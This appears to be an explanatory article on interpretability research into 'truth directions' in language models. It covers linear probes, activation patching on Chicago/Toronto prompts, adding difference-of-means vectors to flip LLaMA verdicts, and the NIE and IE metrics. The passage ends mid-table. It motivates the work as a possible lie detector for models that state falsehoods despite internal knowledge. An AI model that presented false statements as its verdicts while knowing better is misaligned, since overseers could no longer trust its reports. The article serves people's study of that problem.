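# Flipping a language model's true/false judgments by adding or patching truth directions

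## What is a truth direction, and what counts as flipping a verdict?

A language model can judge whether a plain statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is TRUE or FALSE. Since 2023, researchers have tried to change that verdict without changing the statement, by altering some of the numbers the model computes while processing it. They usually use a truth direction, which is a vector along which the model's internal states for true and false statements differ. They compute it from many statements of both kinds. If the vector does represent truth, adding it to the model's internal state should change a FALSE verdict to TRUE, and subtracting it should change TRUE to FALSE.

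The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Much of the interest in it comes from the hope of building a lie detector for models. Models sometimes produce false text even when other evidence suggests that the right answer was available to them. An internal marker of truth would expose such cases, if it exists and the model's answers depend on it.

### Activations and the residual stream

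A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector over "Canada" can come to carry something about "Chicago". The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

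h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to a running vector h, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

This design makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Later layers get their input from it, so changing the vector at one position and layer can affect everything computed downstream. Layers also add their outputs to the stream, so an experimenter who adds a vector is doing the same kind of operation as a layer.

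### Properties as directions

Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property can correspond to a fixed direction in that space. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present, and pushing the activation along it should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The direction will usually mix many of the 4,096 numbers, because nothing in the residual stream singles out their individual axes.

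The evidence for the hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite many successes but also counterexamples in which models represent things nonlinearly, and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For truth in particular, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They conclude that truth and falsehood are not symmetric opposites on one axis, and that models carry a third signal for statements that are neither, such as claims about invented towns.

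The standard way to look for a direction is to train a linear probe. The experimenter collects activations for statements with known labels and fits a classifier of the form

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is the activation, θ a vector of weights, b a constant, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the probe's estimate that the statement is true. Training adjusts θ and b until the estimates match the labels, and the experimenter then checks the probe on statements it has not seen. The weight vector θ is itself a direction in activation space, so a successful truth probe comes with a candidate truth direction. (Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives another candidate.)

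### Why a good probe is not enough

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, attributes this problem to training the probe on stored activations from an already trained model, without involving what the model goes on to do with them. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property. For example, if most true statements in the training set happened to end in "China", a detector for that word would look like a truth probe. Or the activations may contain information about the property itself, left over from earlier processing, that no later layer uses.

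To test whether a model uses a feature that a probe finds, experimenters can change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, removed whatever the probes could find from the activations, and measured whether the model got worse at predicting words. Removing an easily probed property did not necessarily cause a large drop. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Belinkov also reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. So some probes find features the model uses and others don't, and an experimenter can't tell which kind they have from accuracy alone.

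To flip a verdict, the experimenter pushes the activation of a false statement towards the activations of true ones. If the model then judges the statement true, something along that direction has a causal influence on its answer. That could still be a feature that correlates with truth, rather than truth itself. Barez and colleagues warn that a single intervention can shift several features at once, or can produce the desired behaviour through an unintended pathway.

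### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without using any labels. They take a yes-no question, for instance whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". Exactly one version is true. The versions also differ trivially in their last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and does the same for "No". It then fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ and minimises, on average over all the pairs,

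[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only when at least one of them is near zero, which rules out the uninformative solution of 0.5 for both. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels.

However, the CCS formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that takes opposite values in the two versions would satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites an objection by Farquhar and colleagues that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

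Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 sentences labeled true or false on six topics, including chemical elements and companies. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The network had three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe and did not yield a single direction.

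In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) moved from reading truth directions to steering with them. Using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, they trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They selected the heads whose probes did best and shifted the outputs of those heads while the model wrote its answer. Shifting along the line from the average false activation to the average true one raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%. Shifting along the probe's weights gave 34.8%.

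These results soon drew criticism. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) re-examined the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues and found that both failed to generalize "in very basic ways". Inserting "not" into a statement was enough to make the Azaria–Mitchell probes fail. A truth classifier should handle negation, so this failure raised the suspicion that the probes had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in their training data.

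### Statements built for the purpose

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, which they last revised in 2024, responded by simplifying the material. They built curated datasets in which every statement follows one template on one topic, and chose facts that their models, the LLaMA-2 family, very probably had right. The table gives examples from six of them, all of which except neg_sp_en_trans also figure in the flipping experiments:

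| Dataset | True example | False example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
| neg_cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | The city of Sevastopol is not in Ukraine. |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'neighbor'. | The Spanish word 'imaginar' does not mean 'to imagine'. |
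| larger_than | Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |
| smaller_than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one. |

(Sevastopol is an odd pick for a collection of uncontroversial facts, given that Russia has controlled the city since 2014.)

For the statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark chose ones with more than 500,000 inhabitants, left out city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false statement about which country each city is in. Because each city appears in both, its name doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. They drew each wrong country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, so "China" ends about as many false statements as true ones. China has many large cities, so if they had drawn the wrong countries evenly, "China" would have ended many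 true statements but few false ones, and a probe could have scored well by using only the last word.

The translation set is built similarly. Half of the Spanish words are paired with their correct English meaning, and the other half with a random English word from elsewhere in the dataset. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous cases by hand. The number sets use the words from "fifty-one" to "ninety-nine", excluding multiples of ten. The remaining 45 numbers form 1,980 ordered pairs, which is the size of each set. Half of the statements in each set are true.

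The negated sets address the complaint about "not", and they also separate truth from how often two names appear together. In cities, a true statement pairs a city with a country that often appears near it in text. In neg_cities, the same pairing makes the statement false. A probe that had learned to detect such pairings would do well on cities but get neg_cities backwards.

"Truth" here means only the factuality of a plain declarative statement. Marks and Tegmark exclude the correctness of answers to questions, which Li and colleagues had studied. They also exclude deception, such as insincere praise for a plan, and obedience, as when a user asks for a wrong answer and gets one. They don't try to separate true statements from uncontroversial or widely believed ones. These categories coincide for facts this simple, so results on these datasets alone can't be used to distinguish them.

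The datasets allowed a stricter test of transfer than earlier work had used. Azaria and Mitchell had held out whole topics, and Li and colleagues had applied their shift to three other question-answering benchmarks, with gains of roughly 1.5 to 5 percentage points. Marks and Tegmark understate that second check when they contrast their tests on unfamiliar inputs with Li and colleagues' work, but they could vary topic and sentence structure separately. They also judged each direction both by how well it classified unseen statements and by whether it changed the model's verdict on them. For example, they applied a direction computed from comparisons of numbers to statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two sets have little in common on the surface, so number size is unlikely to explain a change in the verdict.

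### Reading the verdict

LLaMA-2's base models only continue text, so an experimenter has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is a verdict. Marks and Tegmark use a few-shot prompt, which opens with solved examples. Their example prompt begins with a true statement and its label: "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE". A false statement placing Hanoi in Poland follows in the same format, with the label FALSE. The statement being tested comes last, without a label: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The next token the model predicts is its verdict.

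Instead of recording only the winning word, they take the difference between two probabilities, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.04 and FALSE 0.90, the score is −0.86, a confident FALSE. The score can run from −1 to +1, and zero marks the point where neither answer leads. (When they copy activations from one prompt into another, they use log probabilities instead.)

Strictly, a verdict flips when the intervention changes the sign of its score, so that a false statement that scored below zero now scores above it, or a true one that scored above zero now scores below it. Marks and Tegmark report averages over many statements, which can move a long way while some individual verdicts stay the same. Models also misjudge many statements without any intervention. When Azaria and Mitchell prompted the older model OPT-6.7B with solved examples, it leaned towards "true"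 whatever the statement, and even after they corrected for this it was right only about 54% of the time. Marks and Tegmark also found few-shot prompting a surprisingly weak way to sort true statements from false ones. A shift in the score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the model's ordinary scores for true and false statements are, so Marks and Tegmark measure shifts relative to that gap.

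## What happens when activations from a true statement are copied into a false one?

Before computing a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark had to decide where in the model to look for one. Their prompt has about 40 tokens and LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, so there are about 1,600 activations. To find which ones affect the verdict, they used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run at the same layer and token. Patching can change a FALSE verdict to TRUE without using a truth direction.

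### The Chicago and Toronto prompts

The experiment needs two prompts that differ in one word. The false one is the few-shot prompt quoted earlier, with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as its last statement. The true one has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The steps are:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the residual-stream activation at every layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but at one layer and one position put in the stored activation from the Toronto run. Everything downstream then computes with the replacement.
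3. Read off log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) at the end of the prompt.
4. Repeat for every other combination of layer and position.

The baseline is an unaltered run of the Chicago prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, therefore describes patching as using two prompts and three runs.

The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. They are identical up to the city name, and activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so copying activations from before the city name changes nothing. That leaves about nine tokens to patch, from the city name to the final colon, which takes about 360 patched runs.

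The logarithms make small effects visible. Suppose a patch raises P(TRUE) from 0.001 to 0.05 while P(FALSE) stays at 0.90. The difference in probability barely changes (−0.899 to −0.85), but the difference in log probability rises from −6.8 to −2.9. This helps locate relevant information, but a position can stand out even if patching it doesn't flip the verdict, which is still FALSE in this example.

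### Three groups of positions

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of activations that move the score, which they label (a), (b) and (c).

Group (a) lies over the city name, in the lower layers. It probably holds the model's representation of the word "Chicago" or "Toronto", so copying it amounts to changing the word in the prompt. It can't hold the truth of the statement, because the model has not reached "Canada" yet.

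Group (c) lies over the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Applying the model's final output step directly to these activations gives words like "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top candidates, so copying the activations transfers the answer itself.

Group (b) lies in between, over the last word of the statement and the period after it. By then the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the words "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that group (b) represents whether the statement is true, because its position suggests that it holds information about the full statement and because it affects the verdict.

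An earlier version of their paper used a Spanish example. The last statement was "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'", and the experimenters changed "floor" to "one". Group (a) was at that English word. So group (a) moves with the changed word, as it should if it only holds that word's identity. Group (b) stayed at the token that ends the clause, in layers 7 to 13 of the original LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B.

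The groups also form a sequence. Copying "Toronto" into the city position works only in the lower layers, because by the higher layers later positions have already drawn on "Chicago". Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a patch can fail simply because later positions have used the original activations in the layers below. An unchanged output therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, as *PatchLens* says it does.

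Group (b) was the natural place to add truth directions, because the city name has no truth value to change yet, and a vector added at the last token might only promote the word TRUE. Marks and Tegmark chose to read activations at the period, at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. They preferred the period, which is the same token in every statement, because activations over the last word sometimes cluster by what the word is, regardless of whether the statement is true.

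However, (b) and (c) aren't completely separate. The solved examples have shown the model twice that a label follows each statement, so the activation over the period could include some preparation of the answer.

### How general is the middle group?

The map for each model and dataset comes from one pair of prompts. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B have a group (b) for cities and for sp_en_trans, the Spanish translation statements. LLaMA-2-70B has one for cities but not for sp_en_trans. So even within one family of models, the end of the statement may not be the right place to intervene for every kind of statement.

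Other model families vary more. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models to answer questions about short passages of facts and rules. They set activations to zero, either at the periods and question marks or everywhere else, and checked whether the models still answered well. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the activations at the punctuation were both necessary and sufficient for good answers. The same held in only one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in no layer of a Gemma model. The task involves applying rules rather than recalling facts, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to expect a group (b) in every model.

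Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the general practice of reading truth from the last token. They argue that reading only the period in "Boston is in the US." assumes the model has moved the whole truth signal there intact. They would let the probe find the relevant position instead of fixing it in advance.

### Many pairs instead of one

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, repeated the patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and averaged the results over many pairs. Averaging by position requires the tokens to line up, so they kept only statements with the same token pattern. For statements about cities, the city name had to be three tokens long and the country name one. They paired each true statement with a false one that names the same country but a different city, following the form of "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle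 is in France".

For Llama, this left 238 pairs from cities but only 25 from sp_en_trans. For Mistral, it left 229 and 11. Some false statements appear in several pairs. Each prompt opened with four solved examples, two true and two false. Their order was the same within each pair but varied between pairs.

Three positions had a consistent influence: the subject (here the city), the object (the country) and the last token. The subject and the last token also had an influence in the Chicago experiment. The country is the same word in both prompts, so its influence must come from information its activation has picked up from the city.

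Unlike Marks and Tegmark, Du and colleagues don't single out the punctuation. The two accounts overlap, since group (b) includes the last word of the statement, which in the cities dataset is the country. But Du and colleagues describe the subject and object tokens as sites where the model stores knowledge, while Marks and Tegmark take the end of the statement to hold its truth value. A patching map is consistent with either interpretation. Du and colleagues then added truth directions at the last token of the statement, in layers 8 to 12 of Llama and 8 to 13 of Mistral, which also shifted verdicts strongly. This location is close to the one Marks and Tegmark chose.

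### Before and after post-training

Du and colleagues mainly wanted to compare base models with their post-trained versions. They made one patching map per model and computed the correlation between the maps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the base model's map and those of its post-trained versions was between about 0.98 and 0.998 on all seven datasets. This held for both the finished assistant and a version with only supervised fine-tuning (training on example dialogues, usually the first stage of post-training).

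Most of the Mistral figures were similar, but one comparison found almost no correlation (−0.08). The fine-tuned Mistral model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements from neg_sp_en_trans, the negated translations. If a model already answers TRUE to false statements, almost any patch seems to work, so the map can't show which patches matter.

The high correlations somewhat overstate how closely the maps match. Before comparing two maps, Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 steps and set values in the lower ten to zero. The correlation therefore mostly measures whether the strongest positions coincide. They do, but individual cells still differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaling also removes the absolute size of the effects, so two models can have matching maps even if patching flips many more verdicts in one than in the other.

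Du and colleagues also patched between models, copying activations for a true statement from the base model into the post-trained model while it processed the false statement. This nearly always worked. Patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to raise the score. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

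Laubrock found a case where the reverse direction works very well. The base models OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B answered "False" to almost every negated city statement, even though a linear probe could perfectly separate the true ones from the false ones. Supervised fine-tuning largely or fully corrected the answers. Laubrock then ran both versions of each model on the same prompts and copied the fine-tuned model's layer 16 activations, at all positions after the statement, into the base model.

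The outcome measure was sensitivity (d′), or how well a model's scores rank true statements above false ones. Zero is chance, and a negative value means false statements tend to score higher. The patch raised OLMo 2's sensitivity from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15, about the same as the fine-tuned models.

These results don't strictly contradict each other. Du and colleagues copied one position at a time from a true statement into a false one, whereas Laubrock copied several positions at once and kept the statement the same. But a base model evidently can use activations from a post-trained model in some cases, so the failures Du and colleagues report aren't a general rule.

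Laubrock's experiments also bear on whether activations at the end of a statement merely prepare an answer. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations of the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Copying them still transferred 75% when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so that the model processed the statement before any information about the task. At least in OLMo 2, therefore, the statement's activations contain something that helps determine the verdict and doesn't depend on the question. In Apertus, copying them transferred at most 23% with the original prompt and did not help with the reordered one.

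### What a copied activation carries

When patching flips a verdict, it shows that the difference between the two activations matters, but not which part of the difference. In LLaMA-2-13B, each patch replaces all 5,120 numbers of a vector. At the period token, these may encode that the statement is true, but also that the city is Toronto, that the city and the country often occur together, or that the sentence is an expected one. Any of these could produce the same flip. As Laubrock notes, a patch transfers everything that has accumulated at a position in the layers below, so it locates a difference without identifying the computation behind it.

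Chauhan and colleagues took two passages, one starting "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple.", and copied the activation at the first period from the second passage into the first. Then they asked the model about the second passage, for instance whether Ben is purple. When they patched layer 4 of the DeepSeek model, its answers matched the second passage about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for the layers around it. The swap had almost no effect in Gemma. So the activation at a period can carry the content of a sentence, at least in some models. If that also happens in the Chicago experiment, the later layers may be judging the statement about Toronto, and the period need not hold anything like a truth value.

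Better controls help only partly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends using inputs that differ in a controlled way and patching in unrelated states as a control. The Chicago and Toronto prompts meet the first condition, but changing one word changes the city, its association with Canada and the truth of the sentence all at once. One could instead copy the activations at the period of an unrelated true statement, such as one placing Osaka in Japan. Copied information about Toronto could not then cause a flip, but the model might still be judging the imported statement instead of the one in the prompt.

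Copying only part of the activation has its own pitfalls, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed. Marks and Tegmark instead stopped copying from individual statements and added a truth direction to the activations in group (b). They used the same vector for every statement, so it can't supply the right city for each. Each city in the cities dataset appears in both a true and a false statement, so taking the difference between the average true and false activations largely cancels what is specific to any city, but not properties that accompany truth throughout the dataset, such as the close association between a city and its country.

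## How is a truth direction added, and how is the flip scored?

Patching needs a suitable true statement for every false one, whereas an experimenter can compute a truth direction once and add it to any statement. Marks and Tegmark proceed roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on labeled true and false statements and store the residual-stream activation at the end of each one, at a chosen layer.
2. Compute a truth direction from the stored activations.
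3. Set the length of the vector.
4. Put a new statement at the end of the few-shot prompt and run the model on it. At the chosen layers and positions, add the vector if the statement is false, or subtract it if the statement is true.
5. Read P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) at the end of the prompt.
6. Repeat for all test statements, average the scores, and compare the averages with those from unaltered runs.

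For the difference-of-means direction, step 2 is a subtraction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The weight vector of a logistic-regression or CCS probe can take its place, and Marks and Tegmark tested all three.

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced one version of the experiment using their software framework of the same name. They stored LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the last token of each statement in cities and neg_cities and took the difference of means. Then they ran the model on the Spanish translation statements and added or subtracted this difference vector at two positions around the final period, in layers 8 to 14. The core of this is about ten lines of code, and the scores were within 0.03 of the originals.

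Du and colleagues computed their directions from bare statements, without solved examples or a request for a verdict. They used the few-shot prompt only when they added the vector. Because a bare statement doesn't ask for a TRUE or FALSE answer, the direction shouldn't include signals that prepare one, as a patched activation might.

### Setting the length

A vector that is too short has no visible effect, and one that is too long breaks the model's output. In a separate experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues added a vector associated with California to a small Gemma model while it responded to four unrelated prompts. At a strength of 420, two responses contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four turned into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

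Marks and Tegmark use the probe to set the length. They scale θ so that

p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺)

This means that the average false activation plus the vector must get the same probe score as the average true activation. For a linear probe with weights w, that happens when w · θ = w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻). The vector has to point along w, so θ = c·w, and solving for c gives

c = w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / (w · w)

For example (with invented numbers), if w · μ⁻ is −3, w · μ⁺ is +3 and w · w is 4, then c is 6/4 = 1.5. For the difference of means, w is μ⁺ − μ⁻, so c is 1 and the vector needs no rescaling. The scaled logistic-regression vector is shorter than the difference of means unless both point in exactly the same direction, which matters when comparing the two.

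However, the rule only describes a single addition at the layer where the activations came from. Marks and Tegmark add the vector at every layer of group (b), the activations at the end of the statement. Layers don't overwrite the residual stream, so after additions in layers 8 to 14 it contains seven copies of the vector, plus any changes the layers made in response. Du and colleagues add five copies, in layers 8 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Unless the layers counteract the additions, the average false statement's activation ends up well past the average true statement's.

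### Scoring the average shift

Let F and T be the average scores of false and true statements in unaltered runs, and F\* and T\* the averages after the intervention. Marks and Tegmark's measure is the normalized indirect effect (NIE):

false-to-true: NIE = (F\* − F) / (T − F)

true-to-false: NIE = (T\* − T) / (F − T)

An NIE of 0 means that the intervention did not change the average score. An NIE of 1 means that false statements now score as high, on average, as true statements ordinarily do, or, when the flip is from true to false, that true statements now score as low as false ones ordinarily do.

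Du and colleagues use the same numerators but divide by the distance to full certainty in the opposite answer. They call the result the intervention effect (IE):

false-to-true: IE = (F\* − F) / (1 − F)

true-to-false: IE = (T\* − T) / (−1 − T)

Suppose that false statements average −0.6 and true ones +0.8. Adding the vector raises the false statements to +0.5, and subtracting it lowers the true ones to −0.4. These numbers are invented, and they give:

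| | Before | After | NIE | IE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-to-true | −0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 / 1.4 = 0.79 | 1.1 / 1.6 = 0.69 |
| True-to-false | +0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 / 1.4 = 0.86 | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |

The true-to-false intervention worked better by the NIE, but the false-to-true one worked better by the IE. This is because the NIE divides both shifts by the same gap of 1.4, while the IE divides each shift by how far the statements had to go, which was 1.8 for true statements and 1.6 for false ones. Neither ranking is wrong, but an NIE from one paper can't be compared with an IE from another. For the same data, the IE is never larger in magnitude than the NIE, as long as true statements score above false ones without the intervention.

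The IE can't exceed 1 because no score can go beyond full certainty, but the NIE can because the average score for ordinary true statements is usually below that. In the example, that average is +0.8, so an intervention that pushed every false statement to +1 would have an NIE of 1.6/1.4 = 1.14. An early version of Marks and Tegmark's paper reports an NIE as high as 1.41, for true-to-false flips in the original LLaMA-13B.

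Adding the vector could have a larger effect than the ordinary difference between true and false statements, partly because the same vector goes into every statement. That includes statements the model is unsure about or gets wrong, which lower the ordinary average. The copies that build up over several layers may also matter. Another possible reason comes from *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), where patching a single direction moved a model's answer three times as far as patching the whole activation, because the rest of the activation counteracted the change. That direction was optimized to produce a particular answer, so any such excess could well be smaller for a difference of means, which isn't optimized this way.

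A high NIE can also occur when the model barely distinguished true from false statements before the intervention. If the ordinary averages are −0.1 and +0.1, a shift of only 0.3 gives an NIE of 1.5 but an IE of 0.3/1.1 = 0.27.

(The abbreviation has a second meaning in this literature. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use NIE for "normalized interaction effect". They shift the activation just before a statement's last words and measure how much more the probability of the correct ending changes than that of a random ending of the same length. They divide this by a measure of the noise in the data. Their values are not fractions of a true–false gap, so they can't be compared with Marks and Tegmark's.)

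### Counting the flips

Adding a truth direction can almost completely reverse a model's answer to a single statement. When Du and colleagues gave the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B the statement "The city of Paris is in China", it answered FALSE with a rounded probability of 1.00. With the truth direction added, it answered TRUE with a probability of 0.94. But the NIE and the IE are computed from averages, and neither measures the share of statements that flipped.

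In the worked example, the false statements averaged +0.5 after the addition. The same average, and so the same NIE of 0.79, can result from different numbers of flipped verdicts. Suppose there were ten false statements, all with scores below zero beforehand. If all ten now score +0.5, all ten have flipped. If eight score +0.8 and two score −0.7, only eight have flipped. If six score +0.9 and four score −0.1, only six have flipped.

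Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, count flips directly. Their answer switching rate is

(statements answered correctly before the intervention and incorrectly after it) / (statements answered correctly before it)

Excluding statements the model already misjudged keeps its ordinary errors from counting as flips. This made little difference in their experiments because the models judged nearly all the statements correctly. Their formula covers only true-to-false flips, but they also check whether false statements flip to "Yes".

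The switching rate doesn't measure confidence. A verdict that moves from −0.01 to +0.01 counts as a flip, but one that moves from −0.9 to −0.05 doesn't. So the rate can be 100% when the model has only become undecided, or 0% when the intervention has removed nearly all of its confidence. Ideally, a paper would report both the rate and the average shift, or show the distribution of scores before and after the intervention.

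A steering test also can't detect a decrease in a rate that starts at 0% or an increase in one that starts at 100%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a test on a model whose rate of truthful answers in the relevant trials was already zero, so the test could not have detected a push toward untruthful answers.

### Choices that make results hard to compare

Experimenters differ in how many layers they change. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) shows that this can matter a lot, though it studied sign errors in mathematics, not truth. In one of its models, steering any single layer flipped at most one answer, while steering two layers together flipped 11 of 39 answers on one type of problem and 13 of 35 on another. A random direction flipped none in any model. If truth behaves similarly, a direction that fails at one layer could still be relevant. Success at seven layers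 also doesn't show which of them were needed.

Yu and colleagues add their vector at every token position. Any method that changes a layer's constant term does the same, such as the one in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). These positions include the last token of the prompt, where the vector might only promote the word "Yes".

To flip true statements, Yu and colleagues don't subtract the vector but remove the direction from the activations altogether:

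x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. They do this at every layer and position. Removal sets the component along r to zero, which need not lie between the true and false averages. If true statements average 7 along the direction and false ones 5 (invented numbers), zero is far beyond the false ones, and the model may never have encountered such activations in ordinary text. Flipping an answer by removal is therefore not the exact reverse of flipping one by addition.

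Strengths are hard to compare between models because the scale of their activations differs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured the variance of activations among statements or texts with the same label. The average per dimension was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a vector of length 10 would be a large push in LLaMA and a negligible one in Gemma. Unlike a vector of length 1, a raw difference of means grows with the scale of the activations, so adding it with a multiplier of 1 avoids this problem.

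Sadeghi and Becker instead make the push proportional to the length of the activation h:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

where w is a direction of length 1 and a is the strength. They then compare directions at equal side effects. For each direction, they record how much the intervention changes the model's predictions of the next token after neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They read off each direction's effect at the strength where this change reaches a fixed small value. A direction then can't win merely by disturbing the model more. They caution that an equal disturbance on neutral text need not mean an equal disturbance on the task itself.

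Stating the strength relative to the activation also makes negative results easier to judge. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that small doses had no orderly effect in two versions of its model. The largest of these small doses was 8.6% of the typical length of the residual-stream vector, so a larger dose might still have worked.

The main settings vary as follows:

| Experiment | Layers | Positions | Strength | Outcome |
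| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and Tegmark, LLaMA-2-13B | 8–14 | End of the statement | Length rule | P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) |
| Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 8–12 | Last token of the statement | 1 × difference of means | P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) |
| Yu and colleagues | One for addition, all for removal | All | Adjustable multiplier for addition | Forced "Yes" or "No" |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Llama-8B | 15 | All | Multiplier of −2 | Log-probability difference between a correct and an incorrect answer |
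| Sadeghi and Becker | One, at about 44% of the model's depth | Last prompt token onward | Equal side effect | Likelihood of true and false answers |

The studies also differ in whether the model is free to answer something else, which the last column doesn't show. Yu and colleagues rule out every token except "Yes" and "No". When they left the answer free, models occasionally replied with words such as "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention. Restricting the answer prevents such replies, but it also hides cases where the intervention would have made the model produce nonsense.

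Leaving the answer free has the opposite problem. If an intervention breaks the model so that it gives neither TRUE nor FALSE any probability, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) becomes zero. In the worked example, the false statements would rise from −0.6 to 0, for an NIE of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, even though the model judged none of them TRUE. The true statements would fall from +0.8 to 0, for an NIE of 0.57. An experimenter can detect this by also reporting P(TRUE) + P(FALSE), which drops from close to 1 towards zero if the model stops answering the question.

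## How large were the effects in the first experiments?

Marks and Tegmark ran their interventions on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They computed directions from four sets of true and false statements: cities alone, cities with neg_cities, larger_than alone, and larger_than with smaller_than. They tested every direction on sp_en_trans, a set of statements about Spanish translations, so each result shows whether a direction works on a new topic. The prompt opened with two labeled examples, one saying that 'fruta' means 'goat' (FALSE) and one saying that 'carne' means 'meat' (TRUE).

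The table gives the normalized indirect effects (NIEs). CCS needs pairs of opposite statements, so it appears only for the two combined training sets.

| Training set | Direction | 13B, false-to-true | 13B, true-to-false | 70B, false-to-true | 70B, true-to-false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
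| cities + neg_cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities + neg_cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| cities + neg_cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| larger_than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
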